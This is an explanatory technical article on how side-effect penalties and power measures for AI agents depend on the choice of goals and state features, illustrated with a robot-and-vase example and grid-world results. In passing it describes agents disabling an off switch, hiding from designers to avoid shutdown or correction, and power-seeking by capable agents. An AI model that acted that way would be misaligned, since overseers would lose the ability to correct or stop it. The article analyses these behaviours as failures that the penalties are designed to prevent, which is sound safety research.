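# Choosing goals and state features when measuring an AI system's power

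## What measures of power compute

In AI research, a measure of power is a formula that scores how well an agent could achieve many different goals from its present situation. An agent is anything that chooses actions, usually a robot or a program. Some researchers use such a formula in training to penalize side effects, because an action that damages the surroundings tends to make many goals harder to reach. Others use one to work out whether a capable agent would try to gain control over its surroundings whatever its goal. More recently, researchers have also used these measures to check how much control people keep when they share an environment with AI systems.

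Before any of these formulas can give a number, someone has to choose which goals count and how heavily, and which features of the world the model records. Both choices are easy to overlook in the published formulas because they are contained in a summation sign or the symbol for the set of states.

### The vase room

Most of the measures assume a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts one step at a time. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A state is a complete description of the world as modelled at that moment, so if the designer leaves out the colour of the walls, two rooms that differ only in wall colour are the same state.

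Suppose a robot is in the middle of a room with a vase in it. The robot can wait, knock the vase over, or drive to the left or right side of the room, where its run ends. The state records where the robot is and whether the vase is intact or broken. There are four end states (left or right, intact or broken) and two states in which the robot is still in the middle. Nobody can mend the vase, so the robot can reach all four end states while the vase is intact but only two of them once it breaks.

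A reward function, which here represents a goal, gives a number to each state or to each pair of state and action. The goal of finishing on the left with the vase intact is a reward function that gives 1 to that end state and 0 to the other three. A goal can also be graded, for example by giving 0.9 to left and intact, 0.3 to right and intact, 0.6 to left and broken, and 0.2 to right and broken. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later, though setting γ to 1 means no discounting. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

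A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The attainable utility of a state, for a given goal, is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy could collect starting from that state. The textbook term is "optimal value." For the graded goal, with reward only at the end and no discounting, attainable utility is 0.9 while the vase is intact and 0.6 after it breaks.

### Penalties for side effects

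The vase is a stock example in this field. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describe a robot that has to cross from one point to another quickly, with a vase standing in the shortest path. Beside it they set a robot that has to make an omelette, which nobody can do without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would save the vase and rule out the omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward for the task, so that at each step the agent receives

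reward for the task − β · d(s; b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, and b is the baseline state it is compared with, usually the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between s and b, and β sets how much that difference counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by walking into the vase but not the value of the omelette.

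Several choices of d share one general form, which the paper calls a value-difference measure:

d(s; b) = Σ_x w_x · f( V_x(b) − V_x(s) )

Each x is a source of value, meaning something the agent might want to achieve. V_x(b) is how well the agent could achieve x from the baseline, and V_x(s) is how well it could achieve x from its actual state. The function f turns the difference between them into a penalty, which is multiplied by the weight w_x and summed over all sources.

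Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, has one source of value for every state. V_x(s) is then the reachability of state x from state s, which is the attainable utility for a goal that pays 1 on arrival at x and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, this is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Every state has weight 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, and f keeps losses and sets gains to zero:

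d_RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max( V_x(b) − V_x(s), 0 )

In the vase room, the baseline is the robot waiting in the middle with the vase intact. If we count only the end states, the robot can reach all four from the baseline but only two after the vase breaks, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. Adding the two middle states leaves the penalty at 0.5, because the robot then loses three of six states. Averaging over states makes the penalty larger when the robot loses access to more of them. An older penalty, unreachability, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible act, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

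Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, puts goals of the designer's choosing in place of the states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a finite set of auxiliary goals, which nobody asks the agent to pursue and which serve only to measure what it could achieve. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait) |

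where Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards, and "wait" is the action of doing nothing. A scaling term then divides the sum. In the value-difference form, the sources x are the auxiliary reward functions and f is the absolute value, so a gain counts as much as a loss.

Suppose the auxiliary set for the vase room holds two goals. The first is the graded goal above, for which breaking the vase lowers attainable utility from 0.9 to 0.6. The second gives its highest reward, 0.8, for finishing on the right with the vase broken, and its attainable utility stays at 0.8 when the vase breaks. The average change over the two goals is 0.15. A different pair of goals could give a different average change for the same broken vase.

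Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gains in its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, as well as for losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If the designers would switch the agent off when it does nothing, then an agent that hides from them can achieve nearly every auxiliary goal better than one that is off. Hiding therefore counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on all change can also keep the agent from improving things.

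The choice of f is separate from the choice of sources, so one can pair relative reachability with the absolute value, or auxiliary goals with losses only. In the vase room, the two choices of f give different results with any discounting. At γ = 0.9, the robot reaches a broken-vase ending one step sooner if the vase is already broken, so the reachability of each such ending rises from 0.81 to 0.9. The average over the four end states is 0.45 if we count only losses and 0.495 if we count both losses and gains.

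AUP was first tested in small grid worlds, but later work still uses its central term. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a proposal for agents that accept correction and shutdown, includes a term that averages absolute differences in expected utility over a set of auxiliary utilities. One of these utilities can record whether the off switch still works.

The baseline needs as much care as the goals. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent penalized for every departure from it has a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Comparing with the world in which the agent never acted removes this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward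 and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the world without the agent. The stepwise baseline, which AUP uses, compares acting with doing nothing at each step, so the agent is penalized for each action once. Harm already under way then becomes part of the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store, when the wind outside will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the very start, although Krakovna and colleagues' earlier paper had favoured the stepwise baseline. In the vase room nothing moves except the robot, so all three baselines give the same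 comparison for the act of breaking the vase.

### Averages over goals

A side-effect penalty always compares two states. Average optimal value scores one state by itself, which makes it usable for predictions about where agents will tend to go. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin from a view they find in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent the range by a goal distribution D, which assigns probabilities to reward functions, and average attainable utility over it:

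V_D(s) = E_D( V_R(s) )

V_R(s) is the attainable utility of state s for reward function R, and E_D is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probabilities under D. The worked examples mostly use independent uniform rewards, where each state's reward is drawn separately and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

In the vase room, with reward only at the end and no discounting, this average depends only on n, the number of end states the robot can still reach. The best policy leads to the reachable end state with the highest reward, so attainable utility is the largest of n independent draws between 0 and 1. The probability that all n draws fall below some number z is zⁿ. The expected value of the largest draw is the area under the curve 1 − zⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). The average is therefore 1/2 with one reachable end state, 2/3 with two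 and 4/5 with four.

Breaking the vase therefore lowers average optimal value from 4/5 to 2/3, a drop of 2/15, or about 0.13. The same act scores 0.5 under relative reachability. The two figures are on comparable scales, and they differ because the two measures use different goals. Under relative reachability, each goal rewards only one end state, so a robot that can no longer reach that state loses all of the reward. Under independent uniform rewards, every end state has some reward. Half the time, the best of the four endings has a broken vase, and the robot loses nothing. The other half of the time, it falls back on the better of the two remaining endings and loses 4/15 on average.

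Changing only D confirms this. If D is uniform over the four goals that give a reward of 1 for a single end state, average optimal value is 1 with the vase intact and 1/2 with it broken, a drop of 0.5.

The gap between the two measures widens as the model grows. A robot that loses fifty of its hundred reachable end states still scores 0.5 on relative reachability, but its average optimal value under independent uniform rewards falls only from 100/101 to 50/51, a drop of less than 0.01. A reviewer who sees only this drop could dismiss the loss of half the end states as negligible.

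Turner and colleagues found two defects in average optimal value as a measure of control. It includes the reward for the state the agent already occupies, about which the agent can do nothing. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, if the agent goes on collecting reward for ever. Under uniform rewards, an agent stuck for good in a single state has an average optimal value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and of 50 at γ = 0.99, though it is equally stuck in both cases. Their measure POWER corrects for both:

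POWER_D(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_D( V_R(s) − R(s) )

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, and the factor in front brings the total back to the scale of a single reward. The stuck agent now scores 1/2 at every γ. An agent that can settle in either of two states, whichever has the higher reward, scores 2/3. A third agent can stay where it is or move to a second state, but must then step back immediately. Its score falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step. If the robot in the vase room stays in its end state and collects the same reward at every step, with no reward in the middle of the room, its POWER is 2/3 with the vase broken and approaches 4/5 with the vase intact as γ approaches 1.

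*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critical study of the argument that AI systems will seek power, gives the same formula and the same two reasons for it. Thorstad interprets D as a set of credences, or degrees of belief, about which reward function applies, but the formula does not require that reading.

All of these quantities assume that the agent follows the best possible policy, whether or not it could ever find that policy. As Turner and colleagues observe, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be strange to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They illustrate the problem with an environment that has five end states and a number of actions some ten billion digits long. Two of the end states can each be reached by only one action. With uniform rewards and no discounting, an agent that acts at random can expect a reward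 of 1/2, one that has learned to reach the three easy end states can expect 3/4, and only an agent with complete knowledge can expect 5/6. POWER as defined gives 5/6. For limited agents, they propose a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually come up with.

For some pairs of states, no choice of goals can reverse which one gives the agent more power. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a paper on AI systems that can only give advice, Oberman (2026) groups all the futures an agent can bring about from a state into one set. If one state's set contains all of another's, attainable utility is at least as high in the state with the larger set for every goal, and therefore for every goal distribution. This applies to the vase room without discounting, because a robot with an intact vase can still reach every ending that a robot with a broken one can. The goals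 determine only how much power the robot loses by breaking the vase, and the loss may be zero, as it is when every goal's reward depends only on left or right. Where neither set contains the other, the order can depend on D. Oberman treats POWER as one of several ways to reduce such a set to a number and calls its reliance on a distribution over rewards a known weakness. His own measure of a person's power doesn't use such a distribution.

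### Where the choices enter

In the value-difference form, choosing goals means choosing the sources x and the weights w_x. Relative reachability treats reaching every state as a goal, and the weight 1/|S| makes all of those goals equally important. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) concede that people often value the reachability of some states much more than that of others, and suggest a separate weight for each state, which the agent could learn from human feedback. In AUP, the goals are the auxiliary set, which the designer either writes out or samples at random. In average optimal value and POWER, they are the distribution D. Measures of the power that people keep can need a similar choice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines a person's ability to attain each of a set of possible goals, whereas empowerment measures, in bits, how much information an agent's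 actions can carry about later states, without reference to goals.

The choice of features comes earlier, when the set of states S is defined. A reward function over states cannot give different rewards to two situations that the model records as the same state, so no goal can include a feature that the model leaves out. Extra detail also affects the measures, because each additional state takes a share of the weight in relative reachability, and each additional reachable end state adds one more reward draw under independent uniform rewards.

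Recording everything in the state does not solve the problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of these penalties, note that every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms, and conclude that a meaningful measure of impact depends on which changes people care about. In the vase room, if the state omits a single feature, the vase, the only end states are left and right. Average optimal value is then 2/3 before and after the vase breaks, and the penalty for breaking it is zero under relative reachability and under AUP with any auxiliary set.

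## Deciding what the set of goals stands for

If the state records the vase, the penalty for breaking it depends on how much weight the goal distribution gives to goals that need an intact vase. Nobody can judge whether that weight is reasonable without knowing what the distribution represents. Researchers have used goal distributions to represent a designer's uncertainty about which goal the agent should pursue, a forecast of the goals an agent may come to have, or the range of things people may want.

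The vase room shows how much the choice of goals can affect the measurement. Take three goals that each give a reward of 1 for finishing on the right. The plain goal has no other condition, the careful goal also requires the vase to be intact, and the destructive goal requires it to be broken. The robot can achieve any of the three while the vase is intact, but breaking it makes the careful goal impossible. Without discounting, breaking the vase lowers average attainable utility by exactly the weight on the careful goal.

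A designer who asked for the right-hand side, and who sees a small chance that the vase matters too, might give the careful goal a probability of 0.05 and the plain goal 0.95. The drop is then 0.05. If training rewarded the robot for reaching the right side and never involved a vase, it gives a forecaster no way to tell the three goals apart. With no other evidence, the forecaster might give each a probability of one third, and the drop is then 0.33. If two people use the room and only one cares about the vase, counting them equally gives the careful goal a weight of 0.5.

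That last weight expresses how much each person counts, not a probability, because both people have their goals at the same time. The attainable utility would also have to be the person's, not the robot's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn to care for others, points out that AUP and a related method based on future tasks protect the agent's own options. For example, a robot that locks the vase's owner out of the room keeps all of its own options.

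### Forecasting what an agent may want

In their paper on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues let D stand for prior beliefs about the agent's reward function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes what such beliefs should be for someone who knows nothing about the agent's final goals. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes should not change the probability of a utility assignment, no assignment should be ruled out in advance, and the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes should be zero. Tarsney concludes that these conditions support some general claims about power but may predict little, because agents often face options that nobody can rank by power without knowing more about the agents' goals.

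Forecasters usually have some information about an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, object that training shapes the goals an agent learns, so those goals are not random draws from all possible rewards. Krakovna and Kramar keep only the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" remain. They then treat all the remaining goals as equally likely, which they list as a simplifying assumption.

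*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives reasons to doubt that step. It bases its forecast on how strongly training selects for the behavior each motivation produces, and on other influences such as imitation of human text and a bias towards simpler motivations. The number of goals of a given kind is only one of the considerations.

### Acting before the true goal arrives

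A designer's uncertainty has a different source, which is that the written reward function may be wrong. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers write one, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it where it turns out to be wrong. They can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but correcting the reward does not repair equipment the robot has already broken. On this reading, the weight on a side-effect penalty loosely reflects how wrong the designers think their reward may be.

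*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) turns this into a mathematical model, the delayed specification assistance game. The human knows the true reward function, while the assistant knows only the distribution D that it comes from. At some random time t, the human reveals the whole reward function at once, and from then on the assistant follows the best policy for it. The model concerns what the assistant should do before time t. The paper compares the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who waits wherever many likely customers are close by, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

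The game rests on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, both players can always see the current one, and reward depends only on the state.
- The human communicates but does not otherwise affect the world.
- The time of the message does not depend on anything the assistant does.
- Before the message, the assistant has no way to learn more about the true reward.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of the assistant's behavior, rescaled by 1 − γ, splits into two parts:

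(1 − γ) · E( Σ_{i=0..t} γ^i · R̄(s_i) ) + E( γ^(t+1) · POWER_D(s_t) )

R̄ is the average reward function, which gives each state its mean reward under D, and s_i is the state at step i. The first part is the average reward that the assistant collects up to the message. The second is its POWER, or rescaled average attainable utility, in the state it is in when the message arrives. Maximizing R̄ is the best the assistant can do if the message never comes, and it has nothing to decide beforehand if the message comes at the start.

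The trade-off becomes simpler if the human has the same chance p of sending the message at every step. The assistant then solves the game by maximizing

R̄(s) − ( p / (1 − p) ) · E_D( V_R(b) − V_R(s) )

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where b is the state that a fixed policy, such as doing nothing from the start, would have produced by the same step. This has the shape of a side-effect penalty, with p/(1 − p) in place of β. If the human takes two steps on average to send the message, p is 1/2 and the weight is 1. If the human takes twenty, the weight is about 0.05. In this model an agent that nobody will ever correct has no reason to keep options open, because it will never find out which of them it needed.

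The match with earlier penalties is only partial. Here gains offset losses, whereas relative reachability ignores gains and AUP penalizes them. The baseline b also does not affect the best policy, because the assistant cannot change b. Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to the game, and that the choice of baseline and of f "remains more of an art than a science."

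### Why the distribution can be wrong

D appears in both parts of the trade-off. Its average defines the task for now, and the variety of goals in it determines which options are worth keeping. A designer cannot reuse the forecaster's symmetric distribution, because it gives every state the same average reward and leaves the assistant with no task. The assistant would only be able to maximize its POWER while it waited. AUP avoids this problem by keeping the written reward separate from its auxiliary goals. A designer who wanted to derive both from a single belief could start with the written reward and add a random error for each state.

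The theorem takes D as given, whatever it is. Suppose the designer in the vase room gives the careful goal a probability of zero. The robot then expects the same reward with or without the vase, so it breaks the vase to save a step, and this is the correct solution of the game. When the human reveals that the careful goal was the true one, the robot can no longer achieve it because the vase is already broken. Turner and colleagues accept that D is hard to specify in practice. They suggest that existing side-effect methods may produce behavior reasonably insensitive to D, and leave the question to later theoretical work.

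The assumption about when the message arrives may also fail. A real assistant could hide from the people who would correct it to keep its options open, or it could wander out of their reach. The paper warns about both cases, but its model excludes them because the message arrives on schedule wherever the assistant goes.

*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on whether agents have reason to resist human override, argues that an agent can be uncertain about its own objective only if it is designed to treat that objective as an unknown to be inferred. Current post-training optimizes behavior against fixed reward signals and specifies no such unknown. If so, D for current systems describes what the designers believe, and they have to build D into a penalty or an external check themselves.

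### The experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the idea in two small grid worlds. In Options, an agent that takes the direct route to the target permanently pushes a crate into a corner. In Damage, it runs into a person pacing back and forth. They compared an agent that pursued only the written reward with an AUP agent that had 20 random auxiliary goals. After ten steps, the true goal, which neither agent sees in advance, replaces the written one. The score is the true reward from those ten steps plus the attainable utility from then on.

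When the true goal gave a reward of 1 for standing on the target and −2 for having caused the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. These numbers are large because rewards accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 250 after discounting. The authors say the result is unsurprising because they designed AUP to pass such cases. The reversed goal is a harder test because it rewards the side effect and penalizes reaching the target. The AUP agent trailed on that goal by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage.

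They also scored both agents on 1,000 random goals with independent uniform rewards. In Options, the AUP agent did better on 78% of them, with a mean lead of 15.59 points. In Damage, it did better on only 49%, with a mean lead of 1.22 and a median lead just below zero. They do not know why Damage came out differently. Each agent in Damage behaves the same way in all of these comparisons, so changing only the distribution of true goals shrinks the advantage of the agent that avoids the person from 495 points to about 1.

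### Preparing for an unknown next task

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues consider a slightly different uncertainty. Their agent knows its current task but will later receive another, unknown task in the same environment. Breaking a vase may not affect the current task, but it would prevent the agent from fulfilling a later request to put flowers in the vase.

Their task distribution F gives every state the same probability, 1/|S|, of being the next goal. As in relative reachability, task i pays only on arrival at its goal state g_i. They expect such simple tasks to cover most of what matters, because an agent that leaves two vases unbroken can also do a job that needs both. While working on its current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward for being well placed for the next one:

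r_aux(s) = β · k(s) · Σ_i F(i) · V_i(s)

V_i(s) is the discounted reachability of g_i from s. The factor k(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, so 1 − γ serves as the chance that the task stops at any step. Turner and colleagues note that this is approximately a special case of their own result for a fixed chance of correction, where D is spread evenly over goals that each reward one state.

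An older method, much like the unreachability penalty, rewards an agent for remaining able to return to its starting state. It fits the same formula, with all the probability in F on the task of returning to that state.

The basic version is seriously flawed because, like a starting-state baseline, it gives the agent a reason to keep the sushi from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with two states, where the first changes permanently into the second unless the agent acts to prevent it. The agent has a reason to prevent the change unless the second state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the first to be the next goal. At γ = 0.99 this means a hundred times as likely, so modest changes to F will not stop the interference.

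A filter fixes this flaw by comparing the real agent with an imagined reference agent that has done nothing since the start. Both set off for g_i, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. If the reference agent can never arrive, the task gives no reward whatever the real agent does, so it doesn't affect the calculation. If the reference agent needs three steps and the real agent only one, the reward is the same as if both needed three, so the real agent gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been.

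In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the filtered value of a task is the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(b), where b is the reference agent's state. This value is lower than V_i(b) by max(V_i(b) − V_i(s), 0), which is the loss that relative reachability penalizes. The two methods therefore create the same incentives, but under the derivation from future tasks, the equal weights in relative reachability mean that every state is equally likely to be what someone asks for next.

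Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in deterministic worlds and without any reward for the current task, the filtered agent can do no better than follow the baseline policy. Chance events complicate this. If a visitor knocks over the vase 10% of the time, the agent should not interfere when that happens, and should not break the vase itself the rest of the time. It would need to compare its actions with what the visitor was going to do on that occasion. Krakovna and colleagues do not see how to arrange this outside a simulator.

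They tested the method in five grid worlds. The sushi world tests for interference, and the other four test for side effects, such as breaking a vase or pushing boxes where the agent can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode. "Exact" agents calculate the future-task reward in full, while "learned" agents estimate it with a small neural network.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
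|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with filter | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start fails wherever the task itself is irreversible, as when collecting a coin makes it disappear. The filter's only effect is to remove the interference with the sushi. The experiments are weaker evidence about the task distribution, because they included no alternative to equal probabilities apart from the return to the start. β was set by trial to the largest value that still let the agent do its current task, so it is not an estimate of how much future tasks matter.

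### When breaking the vase pays

A designer can work out by hand what these models imply for a single decision. Suppose that driving around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 0.05 whatever the true goal is, and that breaking the vase lowers it by 1 if the true goal concerns the vase and by nothing otherwise. If q is the probability that the true goal concerns the vase, breaking it lowers the expected reward by q. Breaking the vase therefore gives a higher expected reward than driving around it only when q is below 0.05. For the designer who gave the careful goal a probability of 0.05, the two options have the same expected reward.

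In general, the threshold is the loss from taking the precaution divided by the loss from the damage. If breaking the vase is a loss of 10, the threshold falls to 0.005, and if someone can replace the vase at a loss of 0.2, it rises to 0.25. Very large losses, such as catastrophes, make the method hard to use. For a loss of 1,000 the threshold is 0.00005, and few people could say with any confidence whether a probability is above or below that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that people can usually correct a badly specified objective, but argue that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed one will tend to cause a catastrophe.

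With future tasks, q is the probability that there will be another task in the room multiplied by the probability that this task will need the vase. If these are 0.5 and 0.08, q is 0.04 and the robot should break the vase. Krakovna and colleagues' uniform distribution makes the second probability 0.5, because half of the states in the vase room have an intact vase. The detour is then worthwhile whenever the chance of another task is above 0.1. This caution comes from how the model counts states, and nobody has checked it against what people ask robots to do.

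Some mistakes about q do more harm than others. A designer who puts q at 0.04 when it is really 0.10 lets the robot break the vase, and loses 0.05 per room on average. The opposite mistake sends the robot on an unnecessary detour and loses only 0.01. An error makes no difference if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold, so a designer who is sure that q is between 0.1 and 0.6 needs no better estimate.

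The designer is the obvious person to supply q and knows how much the detour sets back the task, but the designer's q won't help if the vase is missing from the reward function because the designer never thought of it. Turner's thesis gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. The vase's owner is better placed to judge both the loss and the likelihood of later jobs that need the vase. Krakovna and colleagues again suggest human feedback as a source but did not try it. Records of past corrections could also help with familiar objects, but much less with new ones.

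*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP but allows any scoring function in place of attainable utilities. It also tunes the weight of the penalty during operation to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. Someone still has to choose the scoring functions and decide what rate of violations is acceptable.

The agent can also make the estimate itself. *CASEL* (2026), a method for AI agents that use software tools, multiplies the estimated probability that an action is wrong by the estimated consequences if it is. A controller then decides whether the agent should act directly, check first, try the action in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain. This decision also takes into account the burden of interrupting a person.

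Asking can help considerably even when q is below the threshold. At q = 0.04, breaking the vase has an expected loss of 0.04. A robot that asks first takes the detour only in the 4% of cases where the vase matters, for an average loss of 0.002. Asking is therefore better whenever the question itself adds a loss of less than 0.038. The delayed specification game rules out this benefit, because its assistant can learn nothing until the human decides to send the message.

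## Sampling goals for a side-effect penalty

A designer who never thought of the vase cannot give a probability that the true goal concerns it. AUP does not need that probability, because a program can draw the auxiliary goals at random. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 study, agents with random auxiliary goals avoided side effects that nobody had described to them. The sampling method determines how much computation the penalty needs and which kinds of damage it can miss.

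### Five ways to draw goals

The simplest method is to draw independent random rewards. For each auxiliary goal, the program picks a number between 0 and 1 for every state. This requires only a list of states, but the agent then has to learn the attainable utility of every goal. Because each state's reward is drawn separately, the agent can't infer it from the rewards of similar states and has to visit them all. This works with dozens of states but is impractical with billions. Independent rewards also treat every difference between states alike, so if the model records both dust and vases, a goal is as likely to favor a moved speck of dust as an intact vase.

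Relative reachability uses one goal for each state and does no random sampling, so it includes every state in the model. However, it requires the reachability of every state from every other, which means about a million pairs for a thousand states and 10¹⁸ for a billion. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

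A penalty with one goal per state also measures large amounts of damage poorly. Suppose a room holds 100 vases and the state records only which are intact. Breaking the first vase makes half of all arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 without discounting. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. By then the penalty is 0.999, and breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001 in total.

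When the agent observes the world as images, a program can sample goals using random projections. It shrinks the image, draws one random weight for each remaining pixel, and uses the weighted sum as the reward. Similar images have similar rewards, so a neural network can estimate attainable utility in states the agent has never visited. This adds little computation to ordinary training. However, shrinking the image can blur away small objects, and a large patch of background can affect the reward more than a vase that covers a few pixels.

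To use a learned encoding, the designer must train an encoder before sampling goals. The agent acts at random for a while, and a neural network learns to compress the images the agent collects into a few numbers. The reward is one of those numbers or a random combination of them. The resulting goals miss anything that random behavior never reached and any detail that the compression discards.

Goals can also come from likely tasks. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using what it has learned about those tasks as the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job. Each task needs its own reward function and its own training, though the results can be reused. The penalty does not cover damage that affects none of the tasks. They speculate that a small sample of somewhat relevant goals would be enough when the agent sees only part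 of its environment, but they did not test this. In an AXRP podcast interview, Turner recommends the looser approach of writing auxiliary goals in the same format as the main reward. If the main reward refers to objects, the auxiliary goals should also refer to objects rather than to the positions of molecules.

### AUP's scaling term

The units of a random goal are arbitrary. Doubling all of its rewards changes nothing about how best to pursue it, but doubles its attainable utility everywhere and so doubles its contribution to the penalty. AUP therefore divides the penalty by a scaling term:

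R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the written reward, and λ weights the penalty, as β does in the general form. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, SCALE can be the total attainable utility after waiting, Σ_i Q_i(s, wait).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 90 and 60 if the robot waits, and 80 and 65 if it breaks the vase. PENALTY is 10 + 5 = 15, SCALE is 150, and the ratio is 0.1. If the designer multiplies all auxiliary rewards by ten, the ratio is 150/1,500, which is still 0.1. But adding a constant to the rewards changes the ratio, even though it doesn't change the best way to pursue each goal. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward at every step raises each attainable utility by 100. PENALTY stays at 15 but SCALE rises to 350, so the ratio falls to about 0.04.

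Turner and colleagues prove that neither change affects the scaled penalty when SCALE is itself a PENALTY calculation, such as the penalty for some mild action. If one step to the left has a penalty of 3, breaking the vase scores 15/3 = 5 in all three versions. Their proof covers only changes made to the whole auxiliary set at once. If only the first goal's rewards are ten times larger, its change of 100 far outweighs the other goal's change of 5. Differences in units between goals therefore act as weights, and a designer who wants equal weights should draw all rewards from the same range.

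λ has a natural upper limit when SCALE is the total attainable utility. In most of Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can't earn any auxiliary reward after that, so every attainable utility drops to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, their ratio is 1, and the agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, this is 0.33. If λ is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes, whichever random goals the program has drawn. The limit equals the task's reward, so a task worth 5 would allow λ up to 5.

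Using a mild action as the scale removes this convenient limit. In the example with two goals, finishing would score 150/3, or 50, so λ would have to stay below 0.02 for a task worth 1.

### The 2019 grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small environments. Options has the crate, and Damage has the pacing person. In Correction, the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps. Offset is a version of the conveyor belt in which the agent may save a vase and then put it back. In Interference, the agent can block a pallet on its way to a person. The hidden score was 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect.

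By default, the program drew 30 goals with independent uniform rewards, and the agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes. When Turner and colleagues varied the number of goals in Options, five were enough. They argue that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a program would have to draw an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't have side effects."

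The discount factor γ also mattered. With a low γ, attainable utility depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so moving at all incurs a penalty. With γ very close to 1, attainable utilities become hard to learn. In Options, the best value was about 0.996.

They then compared AUP with versions that changed one design choice at a time, with relative reachability, and with a standard agent with no penalty. All but the standard and model-free agents had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead.

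| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
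| Standard | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

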